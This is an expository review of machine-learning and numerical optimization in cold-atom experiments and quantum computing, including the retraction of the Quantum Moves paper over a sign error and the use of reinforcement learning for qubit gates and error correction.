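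The solution loaded up to five times as many atoms as human tuning and lowered their temperature by a factor of 2.5. The group recognized all of its main features, which were dimming the repump light by a factor of about 300, moving the cooling light far from resonance at the end, strengthening the magnetic field and shifting the cloud onto the laser trap. The two experiments had different goals, so this result doesn't show that Tranter and colleagues could have simplified their sequence without losing performance. They could test this by merging their 21 steps into three and searching again.

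Xu and colleagues also protected their score from bad measurements. They estimated the number of atoms by fitting each photograph on a computer, and a failed fit could give a falsely high number. They therefore gave no credit to any run in which the fitted cloud had an unrealistic size.

The same search led to the accidental discovery that some of the atoms formed a Bose-Einstein condensate when the trapping beam was slightly misaligned. Physicists had thought that this simple kind of laser cooling could not produce one. Xu and colleagues proposed that interference in the misaligned beam had created tiny dips in the trap, where atoms gathered at high density. They calculated that a dip would need to fill less than about a thousandth of the trap's volume, and that interference could produce dips that small.

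They then made the dips on purpose, using a device that shapes a beam's wavefront to add two kinds of interference pattern to a well-aligned trap. Condensates formed with both kinds, but none formed in an aligned trap without the patterns. Creating the suspected cause and observing the effect is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of a finished solution. The test explains what the trap contributed, while the optimizer's settings supplied a gas cold and dense enough to condense.

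### Catching a policy that ignores what it sees

A trained policy needs a further check, because in a stable laboratory it can score well by memorizing one good sequence and ignoring its observations. Reinschmidt, Fortágh and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in cold atom experiments*, trained a network to adjust a magneto-optical trap using camera images of the glowing atoms. To prevent the network from memorizing a sequence, they added a hidden random offset to the laser frequency in every training run.

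For comparison, they also trained a network without the offsets. It played back the same sequence whatever the images showed, and its score dropped when the group shifted the laser frequency. The network trained with offsets found the right frequency from the images. It also corrected a sudden mid-run shift after one step, although its training had included no such shifts. Both networks had learned a good sequence for normal conditions, so the difference showed only under disturbances.

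Reinschmidt and colleagues gave the network only one or two settings to control, which helped it settle on strategies they could understand. When it controlled only the laser frequency, it followed physicists' usual approach of collecting atoms at the frequency that loads them fastest, then moving away from resonance at the end to cool them.

### A saturated score in a nanofiber trap

Crump, Sadeghi and Hoogerland (2026) wrote in *Machine-Learning Optimization and Characterization of a High-Optical-Depth Two-Color Nanofiber Trap* that how much physicists can learn from such searches "remains largely unexplored". They used a glass fiber about 380 nanometers thick, so thin that much of its light travels just outside the glass. Light of one color pulls cesium atoms toward the fiber and light of another pushes them away, which holds them about 350 nanometers from the surface. A neural-network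 search tuned up to 17 settings of the cooling sequence to minimize the light transmitted through the fiber.

The cost function stopped working once the search had found settings that loaded many atoms. An optical depth of 5 already reduces resonant light to 0.7 percent, so loading more atoms hardly changes the reading. Crump and colleagues therefore measured later, up to 95 milliseconds after switching off the cooling lasers, when fewer atoms remained. This made the cost function sensitive again, but its value now also depended on how long the atoms remained. Their lifetime in the finished trap was 28 milliseconds. Lengthening that to 31 would leave about 40 percent more atoms after 95 milliseconds, even if the sequence loaded no more.

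As Tranter and colleagues had done, the group checked the result with a full absorption curve. The cloud still lets light through at the edges of the curve when the center is dark, so this measurement does not saturate in the same way. It gave an optical depth of 15.1 ± 0.3, or about 1,400 atoms. The searches had started from settings with an optical depth below 0.5, but those settings were not a carefully tuned human design, so the improvement can't show how far the optimizer surpassed human tuning. Another series of searches reached an optical depth of only 4.5. The group thought a small initial cloud was the most likely reason, but could not exclude a poor local optimum.

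Crump and colleagues found that the magnetic fields mattered most. When they plotted the cost against the three fields that position the cloud, each plot seemed to have a single minimum, as expected if the fields only had to line the cloud up with the fiber. They also suspected that these fields interacted with those that steady the cloud when the main coils switch off, which would explain why tuning by hand was hard. They did not measure this interaction separately.

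The group also investigated what limited the lifetime. They calculated that scattered trapping light would heat the atoms by only about 1 microkelvin per second, in a trap about 100 microkelvin deep, and that collisions with stray gas would allow a lifetime of more than a second. They therefore attributed the limit to laser noise, which is plausible, but they inferred it only by ruling out other causes. Measuring the noise at twice the atoms' vibration frequencies, where it heats them most, would test this directly.

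The group's explanation of how the probe light causes atom losses is less convincing. The absorption faded on a scale of about 2,120 photons entering the fiber, and the group calculated that recoil from this many photons would heat an atom by about 210 microkelvin, enough for it to escape. But those photons are spread across about 1,400 atoms, so each atom would absorb one or two and warm by less than 1 microkelvin. Unless the photon count means something else, recoil can't explain the loss.

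## Quantum Moves: a retracted comparison between players and algorithms

Tranter and colleagues compared a machine's jagged settings with a human design that may have been less thoroughly tuned. In the computer game Quantum Moves, by contrast, people found the surprising solutions and an algorithm served as the baseline. The players' solutions worked, but a programming error had severely impaired the algorithm, and computers can in fact solve the problem easily. The article crediting people with beating computers was retracted four years after it was published.

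### The game and the claim

In *Exploring the quantum speed limit with computer games* (2016), Sørensen, Pedersen and colleagues looked for fast ways to move atoms in a proposed type of quantum computer. In BringHomeWater, the game level they analyzed, a fixed optical tweezer (a tightly focused laser beam) holds an atom near its focus. The player uses the cursor to set the position and power of a second tweezer, and has to fetch the atom and carry it to a target area as quickly as possible. The atom's quantum wave appears on the screen as a liquid, which sloshes if the tweezer moves too abruptly.

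The atom existed only in a simulation, which calculated the fidelity of each attempt. The group looked for the shortest duration at which each method reached a fidelity of 0.999. Physicists use this duration to estimate the quantum speed limit, the shortest time the laws of physics allow for the task. The game's unit of time is 0.39 milliseconds.

The baseline used the Krotov algorithm, a standard method that calculates how small changes in the tweezer's position and power affect the fidelity, and adjusts both accordingly. The baseline started with a duration of 0.40, where the task is easy, then repeatedly shortened its solution and improved it again. Sørensen and colleagues reported running it from about 2,400 random starting points, with six hours of computing for each and some 740 million trials in total. Its shortest duration was 0.29, and two other algorithms did worse.

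About 300 people had played the level some 12,000 times. Some of them beat the baseline at short durations, but without reaching a fidelity of 0.999. When the group used the players' solutions as starting points for the algorithm, the shortest duration fell to 0.20, and a method modeled on these improved solutions reached 0.19. The article concluded that "players succeed where purely numerical optimization fails".

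### How hard the tweezer can pull

Sels (2017), in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?*, estimated the speed limit with almost no quantum mechanics. An atom in an accelerating tweezer lags behind, like a passenger pressed back into a car seat, and the tweezer has to pull it along. The tweezer's potential energy is

V(x) = −A exp(−x² / 2σ²),

where x is the distance from its center, A is its depth, which increases with the laser's power, and σ is its width. The force on the atom is the slope of this curve. It is greatest at a distance σ from the center, where it equals A / (σ√e), with e ≈ 2.718. An atom of mass m will therefore escape if the acceleration exceeds A / (mσ√e).

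The atom has to travel a distance L in a time T, starting and finishing at rest. A simple path that does this is

x₀(t) = L [2(t/T)³ − 3(t/T)² + 1/2].

Differentiating twice gives an acceleration of (L/T²)(12t/T − 6), which is largest at the two ends, where its size is 6L/T². Setting this below the maximum gives

T > √(6mLσ√e / A).

With the game's values of m = 1, L = 1.1 and σ = 1/8, the numerator is 1.36. The movable tweezer's greatest depth of 160 gives T > 0.092, and the fixed tweezer's depth of 130 gives T > 0.102.

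This is an estimate, not a strict limit. Accelerating at a constant rate for half the journey and braking at the same rate for the other half would need an acceleration of only 4L/T², which lowers the first figure to about 0.075. The fixed tweezer can also help push the atom. The atom's quantum wave has some width, so there is no sharp boundary between keeping the atom and losing it. Sels found in simulations that the fidelity rises steeply around the estimated time, but reaching 0.999 takes longer.

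The estimate suggests why people play the game well. The game's physics is almost entirely classical, so the intuition people have from carrying water without spilling it is a good guide. Sørensen and colleagues had described one group of solutions as tunneling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it could not cross classically. Sels calculated that when the tweezers are far enough apart for a barrier to separate them, tunneling takes about 0.2, roughly twice the estimated minimum for the whole journey.

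### A simple search that beat the players

Sels also tried a very simple algorithm, stochastic ascent. It divides the journey into 40 steps and gives the tweezer a random position in each. It then picks a step at random, tries all 128 allowed positions for that step with the others fixed, and keeps the best. After doing this for every step, it starts another pass, and it stops when no single change improves the fidelity. One pass takes 5,120 calculations of the fidelity, or a few seconds on a laptop. Sels estimated that a very good solution takes a few thousand trials. At a duration of 0.1, one of the harder cases, many searches took about four passes.

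At that duration, 100 random starts ended with fidelities between 0.5311 and 0.5364, but no two solutions were identical. Plots of such solutions show the same movements at the beginning and end but different patterns of shaking in between. The shaking stops the atom from sloshing, and many patterns do this almost equally well.

Sels also derived, without any search, a strategy in which the tweezer moves slightly ahead of the atom to supply the required force. This strategy beat nearly all the players too.

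In *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves*, Grønlund (2019), a computer scientist at the same university as the game's creators, checked these results with newly written code. In the test at duration 0.1, Grønlund obtained fidelities of 0.533 to 0.537. Grønlund also tried a plain version of the Krotov algorithm and gradient ascent, which adjusts all the settings together in the direction that raises the fidelity fastest. Starting from random settings, both easily beat the players and the published baseline.

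| Method | Shortest duration with a fidelity of 0.999 |
|---|---|
| Published baseline | 0.29 |
| Player solutions improved by computer | 0.20 |
| Method modeled on those solutions | 0.19 |
| Gradient ascent from random starts | 0.20 |
| Stochastic ascent from random starts | 0.16 |

Grønlund allowed the tweezer a maximum depth of 160, while the original group used 150. This difference changes the time by only about 3 percent, according to Sels's formula.

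The Krotov algorithm's result was the most puzzling, because the published baseline was built on the same algorithm. The choice of algorithm could not explain why the two versions performed so differently, although it might have explained Sels's earlier results with stochastic ascent. Two members of the original group responded in October 2019 that the newer tests had used more advanced tools. To check whether this explained the difference, Grønlund needed their code.

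### One wrong sign

In *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation* (Grønlund, 2020), Grønlund describes what the original code did. It reproduced the published baseline exactly, so the group had reported its output correctly. The fault was in a formula. The movable tweezer contributes

A exp[−32(x − p)²]

to the atom's potential energy, where p is the tweezer's position and A is its amplitude, which in this code runs from 0 (off) to −150 (full power). To decide how to change A, the algorithm needs the derivative of this expression with respect to A, which is simply exp[−32(x − p)²]. The code had a minus sign in front of it. Each time the algorithm should have raised the tweezer's power, it lowered it.

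The baseline still worked at long durations because its formula for the position was correct. It reached a fidelity of 0.999 after a few adjustments and stopped before the power had fallen far. At shorter durations it could not reach 0.999, so it kept adjusting and soon turned the tweezer off. Its fidelity so dropped from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the duration decreased slightly, while the fidelity of every other algorithm declined gradually.

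Grønlund confirmed the cause with a test much like an ablation. The program started from good positions and could change only the power. The fidelity fell, but it rose when Grønlund reversed the sign. Grønlund then corrected only the sign in the full program. The corrected baseline beat every player solution, even though it used only 50 of the original starting points and its other parameters were still tuned for the faulty version.

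The error had not affected the players' solutions. When Grønlund ran the faulty program on one of them, it turned the tweezer off there too, which did not match the published results. The original group then explained that they had improved the players' solutions with a different version of the program, which barely changed the tweezer's power. That version also ran for 25 percent more iterations. Players had learned to turn the tweezer up, and their solutions kept that advantage while the baseline lost it.

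### The second strategy came from the algorithm

The error also affected the explanation of the players' success. Sørensen and colleagues had sorted the improved solutions into two groups, which they called tunneling and shoveling. In tunneling, the tweezer stops just short of the atom and draws it back. In shoveling, the tweezer goes past the atom and pushes it toward the target. They credited the players with exploring both.

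Grønlund plotted the players' moves before any computer had improved them. Players in both groups had stopped short of the atom, and the shoveling group differed mainly in having used less power. The version of the algorithm that improved their solutions could barely change the power, so it compensated by changing the path. When Grønlund ran the corrected program on more than 100 of these solutions, it raised the power instead, and over 90 percent of them kept their original strategy.

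The algorithm had therefore found shoveling, the better strategy for reaching a fidelity of 0.999. The original group's physical account of how shoveling works may still be right, because their mistake was about where the strategy came from. Anyone who wants to learn from a solution produced by people or an optimizer should examine it both before and after further processing.

### The dispute and the retraction

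According to Aarhus University's *How management dealt with the Nature article case*, a Harvard researcher asked the original group for the game's code in the summer of 2017, did not receive it, and did not ask again. Grønlund first requested the code in July 2019. In November, the head of the physics department ordered the group to send it by December 1, and the group did. By December 13, Grønlund had found the wrong sign. Three days later, the group told the head of department that it too had found a serious sign error, and withdrew its October response.

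The following February, the head of department, Uggerhøj, called the article's central claim incorrect in an e-mail to staff (*Translation of yesterday's e-mail*). The university's research practice committee later judged the delay in sharing the code a questionable research practice. In May 2020, critics in the department pointed out that a version of the code without the crucial error had existed since May 2017. Aarhus University records that the head of department found the authors' answers to the remaining questions satisfactory.

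*Nature* retracted the article on July 22, 2020, at the authors' request. In their notice, they attributed the retraction to an error in their code and wrote that "the quantitative results reported are not valid". Science News now carries the notice above its 2016 story, *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*.

The original group could have caught the error before publication by plotting the tweezer's power during a baseline run. They could also have raised the power slightly, recalculated the fidelity, and compared the change with the formula's prediction. Either test would have taken minutes. The group agrees in ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper* that small numerical tests would have exposed the problem in time. They have since adopted standard software testing, comparisons with other groups' results, and open code where privacy rules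 allow it.

The physical-plausibility check would have given a useful warning. The baseline's limit of 0.29 was about three times Sels's estimate, which suggested that a better algorithm might exist, although it could not prove that one did. More computing would not have exposed the error, because every run contained it, and neither would rechecking the players' solutions, because their fidelities were correct.

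In 2017, two years before anyone found the wrong sign in the code, Sels refuted the article's claim that numerical optimization fails at this problem by showing that an ordinary algorithm succeeds. Researchers needed the code only to explain why the original optimization had failed. ScienceAtHome admits that the group had always believed it had good arguments for the discrepancies and should have been more open to the possibility of an error. Researchers have an obvious reason to look for bugs when their new method does badly, but a failing baseline makes that method look successful, so the baseline's code needs deliberate testing.

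### A corrected comparison

The group built a second version of the game with new code, in which players could run an optimizer on their own devices. Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues (2020) used it to compare players with standard algorithms on three problems in *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control*, and made the code public. The players' results were about as good as those of the best standard methods.

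In the new BringHomeWater, stochastic ascent from random starts found both strategies. Gradient ascent from random starts produced more than 20,000 solutions but never found the better strategy, in which the tweezer first goes past the atom. From players' starting points, gradient ascent found it about 13 percent of the time in one test. Jensen and colleagues traced the difference to the starting points. To pull the atom the right way at first, the tweezer has to stay on the far side for about 29 time steps in a row. A random position is on that side a quarter of the time, so the chance of 29 in a row is less than one in 10¹⁷. A player moves the tweezer smoothly and can easily keep it there.

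Grønlund's gradient ascent had found both strategies from random starts. It divided the whole journey into only a few dozen steps, so a few positions in a row would have been enough, which probably explains the different result. The choice of time step can therefore determine whether a baseline appears to work. Jensen and colleagues also tested random starts with longer steps, which found the better strategy at most about 3.5 percent of the time. They expected that random starts made of a few straight lines would probably find it without help from players. They concluded only that a standard numerical search can fail on this problem.

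### Players and a real condensate

Before the error became known, the same group had let about 600 players control a real experiment over the internet (Heck, Vuculescu and colleagues, 2018, *Remote optimization of an ultra-cold atoms experiment by experts and citizen scientists*). Players shaped the laser and magnetic-field ramps that cool rubidium atoms into a Bose-Einstein condensate. The apparatus ran each submission and returned the number of condensed atoms. The screen showed only three curves, with no liquid to suggest what the atoms were doing.

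In a week-long open contest, players submitted 7,577 solutions. The best solution produced about 2.8 million condensed atoms, a record for that apparatus. The count came from photographs of real atoms, so an error in a simulated baseline could not have inflated it. Players could copy one another's solutions. In a separate team contest, players tended to make small changes when they were doing well and larger ones when they were behind.

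A team of theorists also ran an optimizer on the apparatus remotely. In about 100 trials, it beat the best conventional settings by more than 20 percent. Players controlled all the ramps during both loading and cooling, but the optimizer controlled only the cooling stage and could choose just one fixed value for the magnetic-field gradient. Heck and colleagues acknowledged that this difference ruled out a direct comparison, so the experiment can't show whether players or the optimizer searched better.

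The experiment did provide evidence about local optima, which Tranter and colleagues had looked for by adjusting settings around each solution by hand. Heck and colleagues first tuned four conventional traps one setting at a time, and each seemed to have its own peak. They then tried to move gradually between two of the traps by changing all the settings in proportion, but found no path that kept the number of condensed atoms high. They found one when they varied the trap's volume separately and raised the laser power to compensate. The two apparent peaks were part of one ridge, which the group found only after using its knowledge of the trap to choose which settings to change together.

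## Quantum computers: learned pulses, independent benchmarks and simpler formulas

The physicists behind Quantum Moves designed their own comparison, but those who build quantum computers have a standard test called randomized benchmarking. It measures how well a pulse works in the same way whether a person or a program designed it, but it doesn't show why the pulse works. Some groups have also explained their optimized settings, mostly where each setting had a clear physical meaning.

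### A gate is a timed pulse

A qubit is a quantum system that can be in state 0, state 1 or a combination of the two. Physicists picture its state as a point on a globe, with 0 at the north pole and 1 at the south pole. A gate is an operation that moves this point in a set way. In a superconducting quantum computer, each qubit is a small circuit whose two lowest energy levels serve as 0 and 1. A microwave pulse tuned to the gap between these levels rotates the globe by an angle that grows with the pulse's strength and duration.

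The best pulse length is a compromise between two errors. During a long pulse, the circuit has more time to lose energy and fall back to 0. A very short pulse contains a wide band of frequencies, some of which can lift the circuit to a third level, an error called leakage.

A quantum computer also needs gates that act on two qubits together. The controlled-Z gate, for example, reverses the sign of the quantum amplitude if both qubits are 1 and otherwise leaves the state unchanged.

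A good one-qubit gate has an error of about 0.1 percent or less. Preparing and reading a qubit can introduce errors of about 4 percent on some of the machines described below, so experimenters learn little about a gate's error by running it once.

### Randomized benchmarking

Randomized benchmarking gets around this problem by running many gates in a row. The review *Quantum Computer Benchmarking* (2025) describes the procedure. The experimenter picks m gates at random, usually from a standard set called the Clifford gates. For one qubit there are 24 of them, and each turns the globe so that its three axes land on one another. One more gate at the end would undo the whole sequence if every gate were perfect. The experimenter then measures how often the qubit returns to 0, averages over many random sequences, and repeats this for larger m. The results follow a curve

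F(m) = A p^m + B.

Errors in preparing and reading the qubit occur once per run, however long the sequence is, so they affect only A and B. The gates determine p. In the simplest picture, each gate leaves the state intact with probability p and scrambles it completely otherwise. A scrambled qubit still gives the right answer half the time, so the average error per gate is

r = (1 − p) / 2.

If p is 0.998, for example, r is 0.001. With A and B both equal to 0.5, the qubit returns to 0 in 91 percent of runs after 100 gates and in 57 percent after 1,000. A worse detector might lower A to 0.46, so the curve would start at 96 percent instead of 100, but p and r would stay the same.

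A low average error rate can hide large errors in some programs. *Randomized Benchmarking of Clifford Operators* (2018) explains that the average predicts how often a random-looking circuit will go wrong, but many useful programs repeat the same few gates. Suppose a gate has an average error of 0.001, all of it from turning the state 4.4 degrees too far. In a random sequence of 20 gates with this flaw, the excess turns point in different directions and the average error is about 0.02. If a program applies the same gate 20 times in a row, the excess adds up to almost 90 degrees and the average error is 0.33.

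The average can also hide one bad gate among many good ones. Physicists therefore use a variant called interleaved benchmarking, in which they insert the gate they want to test between the random ones and measure how much faster the curve falls.

### Learned gates on IBM machines

In *Experimental Deep Reinforcement Learning for Error-Robust Gateset Design* (2021), Baum, Amico and colleagues at Q-CTRL, a quantum control software company, trained a small neural network to design gates for IBM quantum computers. They operated the computers over the internet and gave the network no physical model of the qubits.

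The group's one-qubit gate was a quarter turn. The network built the pulse from eight segments, choosing two numbers for each that together set its strength and phase. Before each choice, it received a measurement of the qubit's state. Measuring a qubit destroys its state, so the group had to run the pulse again from the beginning for every new segment. The reward depended on how close the qubit came to the right state after the group repeated the finished pulse different numbers of times, with a penalty for leakage. Training took half an hour to an hour, most of it spent waiting for access to the machine. Afterward, the group tested the pulses as fixed lists of segments, without the network.

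IBM's default pulse lasted 36 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A learned pulse of 28.4 nanoseconds had an error of 0.00037 in randomized benchmarking, about 25 percent below the default's. Much of this gain probably comes from the shorter length, because the default was already near the limit set by energy loss and the new pulse gave the qubit 21 percent less time to lose energy. A comparison with a standard smooth pulse, shortened to 28.4 nanoseconds and carefully tuned, would have shown whether the learned shape also mattered.

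A second learned pulse lasted only 12.4 nanoseconds. If energy loss were the only source of error, the pulse's error would have been about a third of the default's, but the two errors were about equal. Baum and colleagues suspected that leakage had increased, or that they had limited the network's choices too strictly, but could not tell which. They wrote that the learned pulses exploit "physics which is not obvious upon examination".

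The group also trained a pulse for a two-qubit gate. The usual method drives one qubit at the other's frequency, and IBM adds a second signal to cancel unwanted effects on the other qubit. The learned pulse had ten segments and no cancelling signal, but it outperformed IBM's default. So the second signal is unnecessary if the main pulse has a suitable shape.

The size of the gain depended on the test. When the group repeated the gate, the learned version's error was up to 2.38 times lower. In interleaved benchmarking, the improvement was about 25 to 70 percent, depending on the machine and the day. The repetition test may favor the learned gate because it closely resembles the training reward. It also lets systematic errors build up, as with the gate that turns 4.4 degrees too far, so a default gate with such errors does especially badly. The learned gate also did better in interleaved benchmarking,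 which is a more independent test, and this shows that it had not merely adapted to its reward.

Reinforcement learning was not essential to this result. Simulated annealing, a simpler search that makes random changes and gradually reduces their size, did about as well when the group started it from IBM's default gate. The group took this as a sign that both methods had reached a limit set by random errors, which no change in the pulse can remove.

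To test whether the pulses could tolerate drift, Baum and colleagues left them unchanged while IBM recalibrated its own gates. The one-qubit pulses remained effective for up to two weeks, and their errors rose and fell with the qubit's measured rate of energy loss. After 25 days, the two-qubit gate still had less than half the error of the default gate in the repetition test.

Beating a freshly calibrated default is a strong practical result. But the group did not also test a default gate left unchanged for the same period, so it is unclear from this test whether the learned pulses resist drift better than ordinary ones. In an earlier experiment, the group had seen default gates on similar machines change substantially about 12 hours after calibration. They suggest the network may have learned to cope with drift because the hardware varied during training, but an hour of training would have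 exposed it to little of the variation that occurs over weeks.

### Passing the break-even point

Error correction spreads one qubit's information over a larger system, so that physicists can detect and undo errors without reading the information. The corrected qubit is called a logical qubit. The extra operations also cause errors, and for years they caused more than they removed. An experiment breaks even when its logical qubit lasts as long as the best uncorrected qubit in the same apparatus. The gain is the ratio of the two lifetimes. Most earlier experiments had gains between 0.1 and 0.9, and one reached 1.1 with a stored state that steadily shrank.

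Sivak, Eickbusch and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time quantum error correction beyond break-even*, stored a logical qubit in microwaves inside an aluminum cavity. The stored state forms a grid, and small errors shift it. About every 10 microseconds, a correction cycle uses a superconducting helper qubit to detect these shifts and push the grid back.

A reinforcement-learning program adjusted 45 settings of this cycle, including the strengths of the pushes. In each round it tried ten versions of the settings, running each 300 times for 160 cycles. The reward measured how well the stored state survived. Each round took about 16 seconds, and training took several hundred rounds. Training produced a fixed list of settings, so the program was not involved when the group measured the final performance.

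The reward used only two starting states. For the final test, the group measured how six standard states decayed over time. They form three pairs, with lifetimes of 2.20, 2.20 and 1.36 milliseconds, and the pair with the shortest lifetime had played no part in the reward. Averaging the decay rates gives

1/T = (1/2.20 + 1/2.20 + 1/1.36) / 3,

so T is 1.82 milliseconds. The best uncorrected qubit in the apparatus lasted 0.80 milliseconds, which makes the gain 2.27 ± 0.07. Without the learning program, using separate calibrations and educated guesses, the group had not reached break-even.

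Sivak and colleagues could explain several of the changes the program made. Each half of the cycle contains a small push, a big one and another small one. A theory by Royer, Singh and Girvin, who also worked on the experiment, required the two small pushes to be equal. In several independent training runs, the program made the second small push larger than the first. The group then simulated the cycle with errors occurring during the pushes and found that the second small push should be larger. The best ratio between the two small pushes depended strongly on the kind of error.

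The difference appeared repeatedly and a separate calculation confirmed the explanation, so this is unusually good evidence that physicists can learn from an optimizer. The group noticed the difference because they could compare the learned value with a predicted one. Tranter and colleagues had no such prediction for the individual steps of their magneto-optical trap.

The program also reduced the number of photons in the cavity during the big push, which made the push much slower. More photons make the push faster, but they also distort it and can bring the helper qubit into resonance with a defect in the material. The group knew about this trade-off but could not calculate the best compromise.

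The program also adjusted the big push by about 8 percent, probably to correct a calibration that was several weeks old. A fresh calibration might have produced part of the improvement without the program. A fairer test would start immediately after a full calibration.

The group also checked that the cycle was correcting errors in the way they thought. They shifted the grid by known amounts, and the shifts that should have been hardest to correct produced the longest-lasting error signals. They then looked at runs without any error signals and found that the stored information lasted 6.3 times as long, which showed that the signals marked real errors.

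Drift noticeably reduced the settings' performance within one or two weeks, and the group had to retrain. *Quantum Error Correction of Qudits Beyond Break-even* (2024) reports a later experiment that used the same training method and reached a gain of 1.81 ± 0.02 for a qubit.

### Tuning a processor from its error signals

In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind (2025) applied a similar method to many more settings. Google's Willow processor can run a surface code, which stores one logical qubit in a square grid of data qubits. Other qubits, placed between the data qubits, repeatedly check their neighbors for errors. A separate program called the decoder uses the results to work out which errors occurred. The code's distance, d, is the number of data qubits along each side of the grid, and a larger grid can correct more errors.

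The group minimized the rate at which the checks detected errors. The more obvious cost function was the logical error rate, the chance per cycle that the stored information changes despite the corrections. But logical errors are so rare in a large code that measuring their rate precisely takes too many runs, and during a real computation nobody would know the correct state to compare with.

In a simple model, the logical error rate is proportional to the physical error rate raised to the power (d + 1)/2, where d is the code's distance, and the rate of reported errors is proportional to the physical error rate. For a code of distance 5, reducing the reported errors by 1 percent should reduce the logical errors by about 3 percent. The group made small random changes to the settings, measured both rates, and found that they agreed well with the model.

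An optimizer could lower this cost function by making the checks less sensitive to errors. To rule this out, the group measured the logical error rate in separate runs after every five rounds of training and didn't use these measurements to tune the pulses. The logical error rate fell along with the cost function, so the tuning had prevented errors instead of hiding them.

In a typical round, the program tried 40 versions of the settings, changing all the settings slightly at once, and ran each version for 100,000 cycles. The distance-5 experiment had 1,582 settings, but each check depended on only about 302 of them because faraway gates can't affect it. The program used a map of these connections to tune each setting using only the checks it could affect. In simulations of codes with up to 38,670 settings, training took about the same number of rounds regardless of code size.

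People had spent days calibrating the processor before training began. The program still lowered the logical error rate by about 20 percent on average, across five runs with the surface code and five with a related code. The group measured the original settings throughout each run so that it could distinguish the effect of learning from natural changes in the processor.

The group trained the control settings on a distance-7 code, using 25-cycle runs and one type of stored state. The learned settings also reduced errors in runs of 10 to 150 cycles, with another type of stored state, and in smaller codes on the same grid.

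The best distance-7 result was a logical error rate of 0.00077 per cycle, which the group calls a record. Reinforcement learning accounts for less than half of the improvement over earlier figures. The same data gave 0.00142 with a simpler decoder, so the better decoder alone nearly halved the error rate.

The group also tested the program by deliberately making several settings drift. Compared with fixed settings, continued tuning lowered the logical error rate by 24 percent and made it 2.4 times as stable. Tuning the decoder as well increased the reduction to 31 percent and the stability gain to 3.5 times. The decoder's tuning used the logical error rate itself, so the measurement of this extra gain is less independent of the training.

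The program took about 130 rounds to adjust to a sudden change, which amounts to between 2 and 22 hours at the current 1 to 10 minutes per round. The group estimates that a processor tuned during a computation could finish a round in 4 seconds, which would reduce the adjustment to about 9 minutes. But the program has to try some worse settings to learn, and these would cause extra errors during a real computation. They did no harm in the experiment because the processor prepared a fresh state for every short run. The group has so far tested tuning during a long computation only in simulation, where it helped when the settings drifted slowly, with each back-and-forth cycle lasting more than about 150 rounds.

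The group suggests that the 20 percent gain arose because ordinary calibration relies on approximate models and may miss errors from unknown physics in the device. This is plausible, but it doesn't identify which settings mattered. The 1,582 settings belong to a few types, such as pulse strengths and corrections for distorted signals, so an ablation could narrow them down. The group could return one type at a time to its calibrated values, then pairs of types, and measure the logical error rate each time. Researchers continue to extend the method to other parts of error correction, as in *Reinforcement Learning Control of Information Erasure in Quantum Error Correction* (2026).

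### Turning a numerical optimum into a formula

Some quantum computers use single atoms, held in place by laser beams, as qubits. For a two-qubit gate, a laser drives any atom in state 1 toward a highly excited state called a Rydberg state. While one atom is in a Rydberg state, its neighbor can't enter one, because the two would interact too strongly.

This blockade makes a controlled-Z gate possible. The laser has no effect on atoms in state 0. If only one atom is in state 1, it cycles to the Rydberg state and back at a rate Ω. If both are in state 1, they share a single excitation and cycle √2 times as fast. The pulse has to end when both cycles are back at their starting point, with the right phase difference between them. The laser's phase has to change during the pulse, because at constant phase no whole number of slow cycles takes exactly as long as a whole number of fast ones.

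Jandura and Pupillo (2022), in *Time-Optimal Two- and Three-Qubit Gates for Rydberg Atoms*, looked for the shortest pulse that allows a practically perfect gate. They divided a simulated pulse into 99 pieces, let an optimizer choose the phase of each, starting from random values, and repeated this for different total durations. The shortest duration that worked was 7.612/Ω, about 10 percent shorter than the best earlier pulse of this kind. This would be about 0.26 microseconds with the laser later used by Evered, Bluvstein and colleagues (2023) in *High-fidelity parallel entangling gates on a neutral atom quantum computer*.

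The 99 phases lay close to a smooth curve. Jandura and Pupillo explained the curve with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a mathematical result that gives conditions any fastest pulse must satisfy at every moment. For this gate, the conditions become a differential equation that determines the whole pulse from four starting numbers. They took these numbers from the optimizer's solution, solved the equation and obtained almost the same pulse, with a calculated error of about 3 in 10 billion.

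This description follows from the physics and the requirement that the pulse be as fast as possible, so it explains the curve's shape, unlike the shorter descriptions that principal control analysis produces. It does not prove that no faster pulse exists, because slower pulses can satisfy the same conditions. The evidence that none exists comes from the searches, which reached the same minimum error from different random starts at all but very short durations. For a three-qubit gate, the searches found two pulses with very different phase curves, whose durations differed by less than 1 percent.

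Evered and colleagues simplified the two-qubit pulse further for their experiment with rubidium atoms. They kept the laser's strength fixed and used the phase

φ(t) = A cos(ωt − φ₀) + δ₀t,

where A, ω and φ₀ are the size, frequency and starting point of a wave, and δ₀ adds a steady slope. The exact solution resembles this curve but is not identical to it, so the formula gives up a little of the optimal speed.

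In return, the group got settings they could easily tune on the real apparatus. The ideal calculation leaves out, for example, the time a real laser takes to switch on. Slightly different values in the formula can often compensate for such imperfections, while correcting 99 separate phases by measurement would be much harder. The same few values also worked for every pair of atoms, so adding pairs didn't require more calibration.

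The group measured the fidelity in several ways.

| Test | Fidelity per gate |
|---|---|
| Entangling and disentangling 10 pairs repeatedly | 99.52 ± 0.04% |
| Random rotations between gates, 10 pairs | 99.54 ± 0.02% |
| Random rotations with a simpler sequence | 99.48 ± 0.02% |
| Random rotations, 30 pairs | 99.48 ± 0.02% |
| Random rotations, pulse with smoothly varying strength | 99.55 ± 0.03% |

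Evered and colleagues had used the random-rotation test to tune the gate, so that test was not independent of the optimization. The repeated entangling test was a better check, and the same settings also worked best in it. The pulse with smoothly varying strength did equally well, so the exact shape made no measurable difference at this level of precision. A detailed simulation of the atoms accounted for the remaining errors, mainly through the decay of the Rydberg state, unwanted excitations, laser fluctuations and the atoms' motion.

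Earlier gates of this type had reached about 97.5 percent. The improvement can't be credited to the new pulse alone, because the group also used colder atoms and a laser ten times as powerful. They did not report how the old pulse would have performed on the improved apparatus. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) lists newer work by the same group on high-fidelity gates, so 99.5 percent may not be the current record.

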